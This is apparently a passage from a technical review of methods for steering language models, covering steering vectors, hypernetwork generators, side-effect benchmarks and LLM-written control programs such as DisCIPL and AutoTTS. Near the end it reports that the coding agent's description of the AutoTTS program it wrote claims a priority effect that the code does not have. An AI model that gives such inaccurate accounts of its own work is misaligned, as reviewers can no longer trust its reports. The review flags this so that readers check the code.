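Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026), in *Control Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small network to choose one sparse-autoencoder feature at every token. The network takes the residual stream at one layer as input and scores every feature in the dictionary. The method then adds the chosen feature's decoder vector, multiplied by a strength computed from training examples the model got right. On multiple-choice tests, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise; on other tasks, it depends on correctness or refusal.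 A value function makes learning more stable.

A policy that chooses among thousands of features can easily end up using only a few of them. To prevent this, Cho and colleagues start each response with a small set of allowed features and add others once they become active in the text.

On MMLU, a general-knowledge test, the policy raised Gemma-2-2B's score from 52.06% to 55.37%, mostly by making the model answer in the right format. When Cho and colleagues allowed the unsteered model to output only A, B, C or D, it scored 55.19%, compared with 55.55% for the policy. On maths word problems, the gain was one percentage point.

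Two other tests show whether the choice of feature matters. BBQ measures social bias, here with questions whose text does not give enough information to answer them, and HarmBench measures resistance to harmful requests.

| Feature that the program amplifies | BBQ, ambiguous | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.17 | 41.46 |
| Random | 58.36 | 45.35 |
| Most active | 59.94 | 48.03 |
| Chosen by the policy | 65.86 | 49.12 |

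The learned choice of feature clearly matters on BBQ, but on HarmBench, amplifying the most active feature does nearly as well. The unsteered HarmBench score also varied by 9 points between random seeds. The method may be more useful for research than for control, because it produces a log of which feature the program amplified at each token. The log can show, for example, where two different choices after the same text led to one right and one wrong answer.

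A policy can also choose among a short list of features that represent reasoning strategies. The router in *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) converts the reasoning so far into one vector and each strategy's feature into another, and scores the match by their dot product:

$$\text{score}(y_{<t}, f) = \langle E_c(y_{<t}),\, E_f(f) \rangle$$

The training data are pairs of a partial solution and a feature. If steering with the feature led to the correct final answer, training raises that pair's score relative to the others. This needs many trial runs, but it turns choosing a strategy into ordinary supervised learning. RISER similarly uses a learned router to choose among reasoning vectors.

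### Behaviours and inputs that resist steering

Average scores can hide many inputs on which steering backfires. Tan and colleagues tested difference-of-means vectors on 40 multiple-choice datasets with Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. They added each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and subtracted the logit of the unwanted answer from that of the wanted one. Steerability is the slope of this difference against strength. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the wanted answer.

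Some behaviours barely responded, and on several datasets almost half of the inputs had a negative slope. One cause was the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the wanted answer was "(A)" and others when it was "(B)", even though the training data were balanced, so shuffling labels does not remove this bias. The same datasets were mostly easy or hard to steer in both models, so the behaviour and its examples seem to matter more than the model.

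Vectors often worked under prompts they had not been fitted to, though less well on average, especially in Qwen. They transferred best when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the new prompt as under the original one, which is a problem for anyone who wants to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

Braun and colleagues looked for the cause in the activations, using Llama-2-7B-Chat and 36 datasets of the same kind. Steering moved about a third of the inputs the wrong way, from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset. They tried seven ways of prompting for the training activations, which produced vectors pointing in quite different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but none was clearly better.

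Steering worked better when the differences between paired activations pointed in the same direction and when the two groups of activations overlapped little along the steering vector. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same datasets, Braun (2025) concludes that a straight line is often too simple to represent the behaviour.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this to six newer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

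$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\|v\|^2}{\text{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \text{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}$$

The ratio's numerator is the squared distance between the two averages, and its denominator is the sum of the two groups' total variances. If the averages are 4 apart and each group has a total variance of 8, the ratio is 1. At a distance of 2, it falls to 0.25. Across models, the ratio's correlation with steerability was 0.76, and it was still 0.74 after controlling for the dataset or the layer. A developer can compute the ratio from the training activations alone, before steering the model.

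To find out why the ratio works, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial activations in which they knew the true direction. The ratio correlated at 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched that direction. It was only weakly related to how many other features were active, and unrelated to how much the features overlapped. This suggests that steering often fails because the difference of means doesn't match the true direction, though the evidence is correlational.

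Better training should help if the problem is a bad estimate of the direction, but a behaviour with no single direction would need a different kind of intervention. AxBench's results support the bad-estimate explanation for many concepts. On the 9B model, a constant vector at one layer scored 0.322 when computed by averaging and 0.903 when trained to imitate prompts. The results for format instructions point to the lack of a single direction, because for several of them training barely brought the activations closer to those produced by prompting. Neither result shows how many inputs a trained vector still moves the wrong way, and the reliability studies tested only difference-of-means vectors on multiple-choice questions.

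## Generating a steering intervention from a written description

Each trained vector in the previous section needed its own examples and training run, which is too slow for a service that lets users type in whatever behaviour they want. A hypernetwork avoids the repeated training. It is a neural network that outputs part of another network, such as its weights or, in this case, a steering vector. After developers train it once on many descriptions, it can turn a new description into a vector in a single pass. The important test of this generated control is how well it works on descriptions held out of training.

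### HyperSteer

*HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran et al., 2025) trained hypernetworks for two frozen models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. For example, the instruction might be "Explain how to sort lists of numbers" and the description "Output using C/C++ programming syntax". The program records the frozen model's residual stream at layer 20 as the model processes the instruction. The hypernetwork then processes the description. It is a transformer that starts training as a copy of the frozen model without the last few layers.

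In every layer of the hypernetwork, a cross-attention module compares the description's tokens with the recorded activations and draws information from those that match best. A small network then converts the hypernetwork's last activation into the steering vector $\Delta = H(s, x)$, which can therefore depend on the instruction $x$ as well as the description $s$. The program adds $\Delta$ to the frozen model's residual stream at layer 20 for every token.

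The training data consist of responses by GPT-4o-mini that follow the instruction and include the described concept; they contain no correct vectors. The loss is the language-modelling loss from the previous section, with $H(s, x)$ in place of a trained vector. The gradient passes back through the frozen model's upper layers to $\Delta$ and then into the hypernetwork, whose weights are the only ones that change.

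Sun and colleagues compared this design with two simpler ones. The table shows AxBench scores, which run from 0 to 2. "Seen" descriptions were in the training data, though the test instructions were new. HyperSteer's scores in the previous section were for seen descriptions.

| What the hypernetwork reads | 2B, unseen | 2B, seen | 9B, unseen | 9B, seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Description only | 0.373 | 0.512 | 0.633 | 0.751 |
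| Description and text of the instruction | 0.480 | 0.547 | 0.760 | 0.842 |
| Description and the frozen model's activations | 0.608 | 0.742 | 0.934 | 1.091 |
| Prompting, no hypernetwork | 0.762 | 0.731 | 1.091 | 1.075 |

Generators work much better with access to the frozen model's activations. With this access, the vectors generated for unseen descriptions outperformed ReFT-r1 vectors trained separately for each concept and did about as well as RePS vectors. A generator can therefore replace separate training for many single vectors. But it scored about 0.15 lower than prompting on both models, and matched prompting only on descriptions it had trained on.

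Training on more descriptions narrowed the gap. Sun and colleagues used between 10 and about 16,000 training descriptions, and each doubling raised the score on unseen descriptions by about the same amount. A deeper hypernetwork also helped, mainly with unseen descriptions. In a small test, going from 2 layers to 20 raised the score from 0.549 to 0.623 on unseen descriptions and from 0.707 to 0.733 on seen ones.

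The hypernetwork for the 2B model is about as large as the model itself, so training it makes sense only if it will be used for many behaviours. Training one ReFT-r1 vector takes about 666 teraFLOPs (trillions of arithmetic operations). To reach the same loss, HyperSteer needs less compute per description as the number of descriptions grows, falling towards 88 teraFLOPs. On the curve that Sun and colleagues fitted, the two methods need equal compute at about 280 descriptions.

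### FLAS: several small steps

HyperSteer adds the same vector at every token of a response. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, propose Flow-based Activation Steering (FLAS), which computes a separate change for each token and makes it in several steps. It trains a velocity field $v(h, t, c)$, a network that outputs which way and how fast to move activation $h$ at time $t$, given description $c$. The program divides a total time $T$ into $N$ steps:

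$$h_{k+1} = h_k + \frac{T}{N}\, v\Big(h_k, \frac{kT}{N}, c\Big)$$

For example, an activation with two numbers might start at (0, 0). With $T$ = 3 and $N$ = 3, each step adds the full velocity. If the velocities are (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2), the activation moves to (2, 0), then (3, 1), then (3, 3). The network computes each velocity from the activation's current position, so later steps can correct earlier ones. If the velocity were constant, the steps would add up to $Tv$, which is an ordinary steering vector with strength $T$.

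The velocity network is a single transformer block that reads the description through cross-attention and the text so far through self-attention. It has 98 million trainable parameters for Gemma-2-2B and 255 million for 9B, compared with HyperSteer's 2.6 billion and 9.2 billion. It is again trained with the language-modelling loss. Jin and colleagues draw $T$ at random between 0.5 and 2 during training so that an operator can later adjust it to set the steering strength. They also penalise the network for producing similar velocities for different descriptions, and removing this penalty lowered the 2B score from 1.015 to 0.932.

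On unseen descriptions, FLAS scored 1.015 on the 2B model and 1.113 on the 9B, with the same $T$ for every concept. A one-step version scored 0.837 on the 2B model, compared with 0.608 for HyperSteer, and using more than three steps brought no clear gain. One step was therefore enough for more than half of the improvement over HyperSteer, perhaps because FLAS adapts to each token. Its changes at different tokens point in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.29.

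FLAS slows down generation more than HyperSteer does. HyperSteer runs its large network once, which more than triples the time needed to process the prompt but adds almost nothing to the time per token. FLAS runs its smaller network three times for every token, which adds 52% to the time per token on the 2B model and 39% on the 9B model.

### Did FLAS beat prompting?

FLAS scores higher than prompting, which scored 0.762 and 1.091, and Jin and colleagues call it the first learned method to beat prompting consistently on AxBench. However, they copied the prompting scores from earlier work without rerunning the baseline. The benchmark's list of held-out concepts is not public, so they chose their own 500 and tested on 100 of them, which means the FLAS and prompting scores come from different concepts.

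This hardly matters on the 2B model, where the gap is 0.253, because FLAS's scores differed by at most 0.03 when Jin and colleagues split their 500 concepts into five groups of 100. On the 9B model the gap is only 0.022, which the choice of concepts alone could explain, so it is fair to call the result a tie. FLAS also scored 0.960 on Qwen3-4B, but the only prompting score Jin and colleagues compare this with is Gemma-2-2B's.

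The score favors some strange answers, because none of the judge's three ratings measures whether an answer is true. In one example, the concept was "numerical references or identifiers" and the question was which of Nietzsche's ideas still influence culture. The FLAS-steered model invented a "High-Impact-Recall-Source" framework with ratings such as "A10B5", and the judge gave this answer a score of 1.2. The prompted model's ordinary answer scored 0 because the judge rated it 0 for the concept. In another answer, about why stars are hard to see in cities, the steered model attributed a count of 181,000 artificial lights to a US government agency.

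The harmonic mean also favours a method that always includes a little of the concept over one that sometimes leaves it out. An answer rated 1 for the concept, 2 for relevance and 1 for fluency scores 1.2. A method that scores a perfect 2 on half its answers and 0 on the other half, because they omit the concept, averages 1.0. Prompting a small model often leaves the concept out. All six of Jin and colleagues' published examples illustrate this, though they chose these to show cases where prompting fails.

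### Other ways to use a description

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *UniSteer*, also train a velocity field, but their training target is the activations themselves. They collect activations from texts that match a description, mix them with random noise, and train the network to predict the movement from noise to activation. To steer, the program moves an activation part of the way back towards noise under a description of the current behaviour, then forward again under a description of the wanted one:

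$$h' = F_{\tau \to 1}\big(F_{1 \to \tau}(h;\, c_{\text{current}});\; c_{\text{wanted}}\big)$$

Here $F$ follows the velocity field between two times, with noise at time 0 and real activations at time 1. A smaller $\tau$ moves the activation closer to noise and allows a bigger change.

Besides AxBench, the training data include personality traits, examples of helpful and harmless behaviour, and lists of up to ten requirements that a single description must cover. All three models tested, the largest with 7 billion parameters, expressed the requested persona more strongly with UniSteer than with other activation methods. The baselines did not include a persona prompt, so it is unclear whether UniSteer has any advantage over writing the description into the prompt.

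*MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) replaces the generator with one low-rank adapter on the attention matrices, trained with DPO and shared by all concepts. The model takes the description as part of its input, so this training in effect teaches it to respond better to steering prompts. Unlike Jin and colleagues, Jafari and colleagues reran the prompting baseline on each of their six models. On Gemma-2-9B, the average concept rating rose from 1.03 with prompting to 1.42 with the adapter, and fluency rose from 1.12 to 1.58, while relevance fell from 1.80 to 1.58.

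Their overall scores on that model, 1.52 for the adapter and 1.24 for prompting, cannot be compared with HyperSteer's scores or FLAS's 1.113. Their published figures match a harmonic mean of the average ratings, whereas AxBench computes a score for each response and then averages those scores. If one response gets 2 on everything and another gets 0 for the concept and 2 for the rest, AxBench's method gives 1.0 and theirs gives 1.5. The comparison between the adapter and their own prompting baseline is still informative.

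### Steering from survey answers

Users may not be able to describe the behaviour they want, especially if it depends on personal values. *VISTA* (Xu, Adams et al., 2026) generates the intervention from a person's survey answers. An encoder compresses the answers into 32 numbers, and a hypernetwork with 2.4 million parameters turns these into a steering vector for layer 10 of a frozen Llama-3-8B. Training rewards the steered model for choosing the same answer as the person, and the gradient again passes through the frozen model. For free text, a larger hypernetwork outputs 16 artificial token vectors, which are placed at the start of the prompt.

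Given about 130 World Values Survey answers from each of 848 people outside the training data, VISTA predicted their remaining answers 2.61 percentage points more accurately than putting the same answers in the prompt. Its lead was only 0.32 points on the questions where people disagreed most. The two methods were about equal on PrimeX, a survey of opinions and beliefs about the world. VISTA's biggest lead, nearly ten points, was on simulated users with food preferences.

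VISTA's free-text opinions on PrimeX matched people's own views 2.7 to 4.3 points more often than those of the unsteered model or any prompted version. Steering with the average user's 32 numbers did only 1.2 points worse, so most of the gain did not come from information about the individual. VISTA's writing was also more natural than that of prompted models, reciting the person's general beliefs in 0.9% of texts compared with 77.6%.

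VISTA can also choose which questions to ask. It picks the question whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the person's other answers, and stops when no remaining question is expected to add much. On the World Values Survey, it stopped after about 8 of 131 questions and kept 93.5% of the benefit of asking them all. But steering made the model worse at predicting people who agreed with the majority, by 3.7 points on PrimeX's multiple-choice questions. VISTA suggests detecting such cases and leaving them unsteered. It does not test whether steering weakens the model's safety training.

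### SteerScope: counting the side effects

AxBench does not test whether a model steered towards one concept can still do maths or refuse a dangerous request. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SteerScope to test this, comparing 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and 9B with 15 metrics. One metric measures how strongly the text expresses the concept, eleven measure side effects, and three cover other languages and how much a method depends on the amount and choice of training data.

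The side effects cover relevance, fluency, general knowledge, language understanding, maths, exact instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts meant to get round a model's safety training) and refusal of harmless requests. For each one, Yang and colleagues compute the loss $D_j$ compared with the unsteered model, as a share of that metric's full range, and then average:

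$$\text{side effect} = \frac{1}{11} \sum_{j=1}^{11} D_j$$

A value of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. Yang and colleagues computed this loss at up to 14 strengths for each adjustable method and plotted it against concept expression. Comparing these curves is fairer than comparing methods at a single strength, where a method can look safe because it hardly steers the model.

On both models, no activation method, including HyperSteer and FLAS, expressed the concept more strongly than prompting without also having a larger average side effect. The strongest evidence comes from PSR with a vector in every layer. It beat prompting on the AxBench score and raised the concept rating on the 9B model by 1.30 points, but its average side effect was 0.12.

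The result might have depended on giving all eleven side effects equal weight, so Yang and colleagues tried a million random weightings. In more than 99.8% of them, no other method, including LoRA and SFT, beat prompting on both concept expression and side effects. When the weightings put nearly all the emphasis on a few metrics, the share fell to 89% on the 2B model and 92% on the 9B. An operator who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore do better with another method. Prompting also lacks a setting for increasing a concept's strength, which activation methods have.

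The next table gives changes from the unsteered 9B model on text concepts. The last two columns show the gain in the AxBench score.

| Method | Concept gained | Relevance lost | Fluency lost | Score gain, English | Score gain, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by a language model | 1.08 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.03 | 0.98 |
| Fixed one-sentence prompt | 1.45 | 0.51 | −0.03 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
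| LoRA | 0.82 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| SFT | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| HyperSteer | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| FLAS | 1.15 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| PSR, all layers | 1.41 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.18 | 1.13 |

HyperSteer and FLAS expressed the concept more than the generated prompt did, but lost about ten times as much relevance. They still scored higher than LoRA and SFT on this model. On the 2B model, the order changed. LoRA gained 0.80, SFT 0.73, FLAS 0.62 and HyperSteer 0.58, compared with 0.84 for the generated prompt. The SFT figures are the least certain because Yang and colleagues tested SFT on only 13 to 15 text concepts, compared with 50 for the other methods, since training all the weights for each concept took so much computation.

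FLAS therefore lost to prompting here even on the score where Jin and colleagues had found it ahead. One likely reason is that Yang and colleagues trained FLAS on 500 concepts instead of 16,000. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, it overtook the prompting score only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts. The HyperSteer version in SteerScope also had only four layers, and a different language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, wrote both the steering prompts and the training responses. SteerScope is therefore a weak test of how good these two generators can be.

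The finding about side effects is harder to dismiss, because PSR shows the same pattern despite having the best AxBench score. A method can raise its AxBench score by adding more of the concept, as long as its answers stay somewhat relevant and fluent, and damage to maths, knowledge or safety does not lower the score. The full FLAS, trained on 16,000 concepts, could therefore beat prompting on AxBench and still have worse side effects, though SteerScope did not test that version.

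### Other languages

Yang and colleagues also gave the steered models instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. On the 2B model, the generated prompt kept all of its score gain in these languages, while LoRA kept 92%, SFT 68%, HyperSteer 57% and FLAS 43%. The generators did better on the 9B model, where HyperSteer kept 76% and FLAS 70%, but prompting still kept more, at 95%.

On the 2B model, HyperSteer added as much of the concept as in English, but the loss of relevance doubled and the loss of fluency nearly tripled. FLAS added less than half as much of the concept. Its velocity depends on the activation at each token, and activations from another language may be too different from those it trained on.

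### How new the unseen descriptions are

HyperSteer and FLAS can both handle descriptions outside their training data, but those descriptions resemble the training ones. Nearly all are short labels for sparse-autoencoder features in Gemma-2, such as "references to Java interfaces and their implementations". Jin and colleagues chose their 500 held-out descriptions at random, so some are probably very similar to training descriptions. Their published examples include both "numerical references or identifiers" and "numbers and their related formatting in data representation". This may partly explain why FLAS scored almost the same on unseen descriptions (1.015) as on seen ones (1.025) with the 2B model.

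Jafari and colleagues provide the clearest test on other kinds of behaviour. Without further training, their shared adapter was better than the best earlier method at making each of the six models answer in a requested language. On personality traits, the two methods scored about the same, both close to the maximum. However, their adapter is not a hypernetwork, and answering in Italian may be an easy task for a model that already follows instructions. None of these experiments used a model larger than 9 billion parameters.

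Descriptions can also be much more specific than a theme. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* with SteerEval, a benchmark that states each aim at three levels of detail. For personality, the broadest aim might be to express autonomy, the next to express it by describing self-directed choices, and the most specific to use the word "self-authored". The table shows personality scores for Gemma-2-9B on a scale of 0 to 4.

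| Method | Broad aim | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Prompting | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Difference of means | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| RePS | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Steering did as well as prompting on the broad aim and on the manner of expression. On exact wording, difference-of-means steering had no effect, and RePS did much worse than prompting. The gap was larger on the other two models, where RePS scored 0.71 and 0.86 and prompting scored above 3. Increasing the steering strength did not reliably help, and sometimes the answers got worse and still lacked the required words.

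These vectors had 70 training examples per concept, so the failures did not come from having to guess the behaviour from a description. SteerEval did not test HyperSteer or FLAS. FLAS might do better because it can make a different change at each token, but it would have to work out which word to produce from the description alone.

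## Control programs written by language models

Steering vectors did badly at controlling exact wording, but a few lines of code can check whether a response contains a required word. A program can also insert the word, drop attempts that fail and determine when to stop, without changing the model's weights. Language models can write such programs, either a new one for each request or a single reusable one that they improve over several rounds of testing.

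### DisCIPL: a planner and a follower

*Self-Steering Language Models* (Grand, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes DisCIPL, a system that pairs two models. The planner, GPT-4o, reads the request and writes a short Python program. The follower, Llama-3.2-1B, writes the text under the program's control. If the program fails, the system sends the error back to the planner, which tries again up to a fixed number of times.

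If a user wants a sentence whose fourth word is "Glasgow", the program's main function, `step`, has the follower generate three words, inserts "Glasgow" and then lets the follower continue. A second function, `check`, tests the finished sentence. Between steps, the program can also add notes to the follower's prompt, such as the amount left in a shopping budget.

The programs use a Python library called LLaMPPL, which Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They mainly use three of its commands. The `sample` command draws text from the model. The `observe` command forces a word into the text and multiplies the response's score by the probability the model gave that word. The `condition` command sets the score to zero if a requirement fails.

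### How sequential Monte Carlo works

The simplest way to enforce a rule is token masking, which blocks every token that would break the rule. Lew and colleagues show how masking can fail, using the prompt "The Fed says" and a ban on words of more than five letters. The model wrote "US infl", which was within the limit, but then had no natural way to finish "inflation", so it continued with a hyphen and "ation".

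Sequential Monte Carlo avoids many of these dead ends by generating several responses at once and comparing them as they grow. The table shows four partial responses at the moment the program inserts "Glasgow". The last opening is from DisCIPL's example, but the other openings and all the numbers are invented.

| First three words | Probability of "Glasgow" next | Share of total weight | Expected copies |
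|---|---|---|---|
| She lived in | 0.03 | 50% | 2.0 |
| They drove to | 0.02 | 33% | 1.3 |
| I love visiting | 0.01 | 17% | 0.7 |
| The year begins | 0.00001 | 0.02% | 0.0 |

All four responses start with equal weight, and the program multiplies each weight by the probability of the forced word. It then draws four times from these responses at random, in proportion to their weights. A typical draw keeps two copies of "She lived in Glasgow" and one each of the next two, and drops "The year begins Glasgow". The program then resets the weights to be equal and continues each copy separately, so the two copies can end differently. When all the responses have ended, the program returns one of them, again chosen at random in proportion to weight.

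Weights can also correct for masking. If a mask leaves only some tokens allowed, the program multiplies the weight by their total probability:

$$w_t = \sum_{v\ \text{allowed}} p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$$

The masked model picks an allowed token $v$ with probability $p(v)/w_t$, where $w_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Multiplying the response's weight by $w_t$ corrects for this division. If the allowed tokens after "US infl" had a total probability of 0.1%, the response would lose 99.9% of its weight and probably be dropped. As the number of parallel responses grows, the results approach those of generating responses without the mask and keeping only the ones that obey the rule.

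Importance sampling uses the same weights but completes every response before choosing one, so it uses as much computation on "The year begins Glasgow" as on the others.

### Valid but less fluent text

Grand and colleagues tested DisCIPL on COLLIE, a benchmark whose rules require, for example, an exact number of characters or certain words in certain positions. They also made a small set of puzzles: structured poems, grant abstracts, ingredient lists within a budget and travel itineraries. They wrote an example program for each type of task, but gave the planner only the examples for the other types. GPT-4o-mini rated coherence from 0 to 10. DisCIPL ran 32 responses in parallel.

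| Method | Sentences, rules met | Sentences, coherence | Paragraphs, rules met | Puzzles, rules met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B alone | 4% | 9.00 | 60% | 8% |
| DisCIPL, check finished text only | 11% | 8.61 | 79% | 25% |
| DisCIPL, importance sampling | 87% | 5.30 | 80% | 38% |
| DisCIPL, sequential Monte Carlo | 81% | 5.71 | 88% | 42% |
| GPT-4o alone | 24% | 9.08 | 87% | 25% |
| o1, a reasoning model | 95% | 7.66 | 99% | 82% |

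With a program written by GPT-4o, the 1-billion-parameter follower satisfied sentence rules far more often than GPT-4o itself, but the coherence of its text fell from 9.00 to 5.71. Sequential Monte Carlo produced more coherent text than importance sampling on all three kinds of task because it drops awkward responses early.

GPT-4o could have made better use of its own programs by writing 32 answers and returning one that passed the generated check, but the comparison does not include this obvious baseline. The check was usually accurate, so the baseline might have done well on tasks that GPT-4o can sometimes solve.

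The planner also tended to make the mistake of comparing responses after every word, even when it had seen an expert program that did not. On a task that required particular words anywhere in the sentence, running more than eight responses in parallel made the results worse. The required words were improbable, so responses that had just used one lost weight and were often dropped. Comparing responses only after each required word would have avoided this.

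### AutoTTS: searching for a reusable program

DisCIPL writes a program for one request without first testing it on other problems. In *LLMs Improving LLMs*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead had a coding agent develop one program for many problems. Their system, AutoTTS, searches for better ways to divide computation among several attempts at the same question. The program controls which attempts continue and when to stop, whereas per-token sampling controllers change how the model writes a single attempt.

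At each step, the program can see the question, the text and length of every attempt, which attempts are still active, and any answers it has already revealed. It chooses one of five actions.

| Action | Effect |
|---|---|
| Branch | Start a new attempt and write its first 500 tokens |
| Continue | Add 500 tokens to an active attempt |
| Probe | Reveal the answer an attempt would give if it stopped now |
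| Prune | Stop working on an attempt but keep its text |
| Answer | Stop everything and combine the answers |

The search looks for a program $\pi$ that is accurate and cheap:

$$\max_{\pi,\beta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{correct}\} - \gamma C\big], \qquad C = \sum_i \ell_i + \kappa n$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of attempt $i$ in blocks of 500 tokens, $n$ is the number of probes, $\kappa$ is the computation each probe uses, and $\gamma$ is the penalty per unit of computation. If $\kappa = 0$, three attempts of 4, 2 and 6 blocks use 12 blocks in total, or 6,000 tokens. In this scheme, 64-way majority voting branches 64 times and never prunes.

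Testing each new program with a live model would be slow, so Zheng and colleagues generated 128 attempts at each problem beforehand and stored the answer the model would have given after every 500 tokens. When a program continues an attempt, the test environment looks up the next stored block instead of calling the model. Each test runs 64 times with different random subsets of the stored attempts.

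### One setting and a log of decisions

Claude Code, the coding agent, wrote a new program in each of five rounds. In early trials, the agents had proposed programs with up to ten adjustable numbers, too many to tune in five rounds. Zheng and colleagues therefore required every threshold to be a function of a single setting, $\beta$, where higher values allow more computation. This $\beta$ is unrelated to the KL penalty in earlier sections.

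Without this requirement, the search produced a program that used 93,300 tokens per question instead of 575,500, and average accuracy fell from 53.1% to 49.0%. Zheng and colleagues call this overfitting to the search problems. However, accuracy fell about as much on those problems (4.5 points) as on the held-out tests (3.2 and 4.6 points), so the program seems to have used too few tokens on all of them.

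Before each round, the agent read the earlier programs, their scores and their execution traces. A trace is a log of what a program did on each question, such as when it started more attempts, which ones it pruned and why it stopped. Unlike a score, a trace can show why a program got a question wrong, for example because it stopped after two early answers happened to agree. Without traces, the search found a program that used 43% more tokens and was 1.5 points less accurate.

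The five rounds cost $39.9 and took 160 minutes, not including the generation of the stored attempts. Based on the average length of an attempt, generating them took roughly 230 million tokens for the search problems alone. Later searches could reuse the stored attempts.

### AutoTTS results

The agent developed its programs on AIME24, a set of 30 competition maths problems, using stored attempts from four Qwen3 models. Zheng and colleagues then tested the final program on two other competitions, AIME25 and HMMT25. At $\beta$ = 0.5, the program averaged 45.3% accuracy across the four models and used about 69.5% fewer tokens than 64-way voting, which averaged 45.2%.

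The table gives average accuracy on the two held-out tests, with thousands of tokens per question in brackets. Adaptive voting, an older method designed by people, finishes one attempt at a time and stops once the leading answer is safely ahead.

| Model | 64-way voting | Adaptive voting | AutoTTS, β = 0.5 | AutoTTS, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 23.2 (914) | 23.2 (617) | 21.8 (254) | 24.6 (481) |
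| Qwen3-1.7B | 34.3 (1,094) | 34.3 (594) | 38.6 (344) | 40.6 (646) |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.1 (1,128) | 60.2 (333) | 59.8 (349) | 60.5 (649) |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.8 (1,196) | 62.8 (486) | 61.1 (379) | 62.7 (711) |

The averages at $\beta$ = 0.5 are equal only because the 1.7B model gained 4.3 points; the other three models lost between 0.3 and 1.7 points. At $\beta$ = 1, the program beat 64-way voting on three models and nearly tied with it on the 8B model.

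Adaptive voting is a stronger baseline than 64-way voting because it was as accurate with 53% fewer tokens. AutoTTS therefore saves only about 35% of tokens compared with adaptive voting. On the 4B model, adaptive voting was slightly more accurate than AutoTTS at $\beta$ = 0.5 and used slightly fewer tokens. On the 8B model, AutoTTS at $\beta$ = 1 used 46% more tokens than adaptive voting for about the same accuracy. The discovered program is clearly better only on the two smallest models.

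The larger models show some signs of overfitting. At $\beta$ = 1, the 8B model scored 5.4 points above 64-way voting on the search problems but 0.1 below it on the held-out tests, and the 4B model's lead shrank from 3.5 points to 0.4. The smaller models did better on the held-out tests than on the search problems, so the average gain did not shrink. With so few problems, either pattern could be chance. Repeating each test 64 times reduces the randomness from the choice of attempts, but it doesn't make up for the small number of problems.

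The program also worked without a new search on a Llama-based reasoning model and on the science questions in GPQA Diamond. On GPQA Diamond, Qwen3-1.7B scored 41.6% using 151,000 tokens with the program at $\beta$ = 0.5, compared with 41.0% using 186,000 tokens with adaptive voting.

### What the discovered program does

The agent named its final program the Confidence Momentum Controller. At $\beta$ = 0.5, it starts five attempts and may start up to 34 in total. It repeats a cycle until it is confident enough to stop:

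1. It estimates how safely the most common answer leads among finished attempts, and updates a running average of this confidence.
2. It adds 500 tokens to each active attempt, or up to 1,000 if the attempt's current answer matches the leading one.
3. It prunes attempts that have disagreed with the leading answer for eight cycles in a row, but always keeps at least two active.
4. It stops if average confidence is at least 0.91 and not clearly falling. If confidence has stalled, it starts two more attempts.

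The running average $\bar c$ prevents the program from stopping because of a brief run of matching answers:

$$\bar c \leftarrow (1-a)\,\bar c + a\,c$$

Here $c$ is the latest confidence and $a$ is 0.5. Suppose confidence has been steady at 0.60 and then jumps to 0.95. The average rises to only 0.78 in that cycle. It reaches just under 0.91 in the next cycle because the code updates it twice per cycle. If confidence is still 0.95 in the third cycle, the program stops then.

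In their prompt, Zheng and colleagues told the agent to adapt the number and length of attempts, to distrust newly formed agreement and to avoid pruning early. They also supplied the code for adaptive voting and two other methods. The agent itself contributed mostly the running average and the rules that link it to starting new attempts. Zheng and colleagues argue that people would struggle to design the full combination by intuition, but much of it came from their prompt. They did not test the parts separately, so it is unclear which of them helps.

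The agent's description of its program is also partly wrong. The agent says a priority system gives older attempts more of a limited computation budget. The code does sort the attempts by age, but it then advances all of them, so the sorting has practically no effect. Reviewers of generated control programs therefore have to read the code, because the agent's explanation may not match it.

### Running some layers twice

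A program can also change the path of each token through the model. In *Evolving Loop Programs* (2026), a language model writes programs that rerun some of a frozen model's layers. The simplest version feeds a block of layers its own output, but this can damage a model that was not trained for it. An older method called Fixed Loop takes smaller steps:

$$h \leftarrow h + \frac{1}{K}\big(B(h) - h\big)$$

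Here $B$ is the block of layers and $K$ is the number of passes. Suppose the activation is a single number, 10, and the block raises its input by 20%. One ordinary pass gives 12, and feeding that back in gives 14.4. Two half-steps give 11 and then 12.1, close to the 12 that the later layers normally receive.

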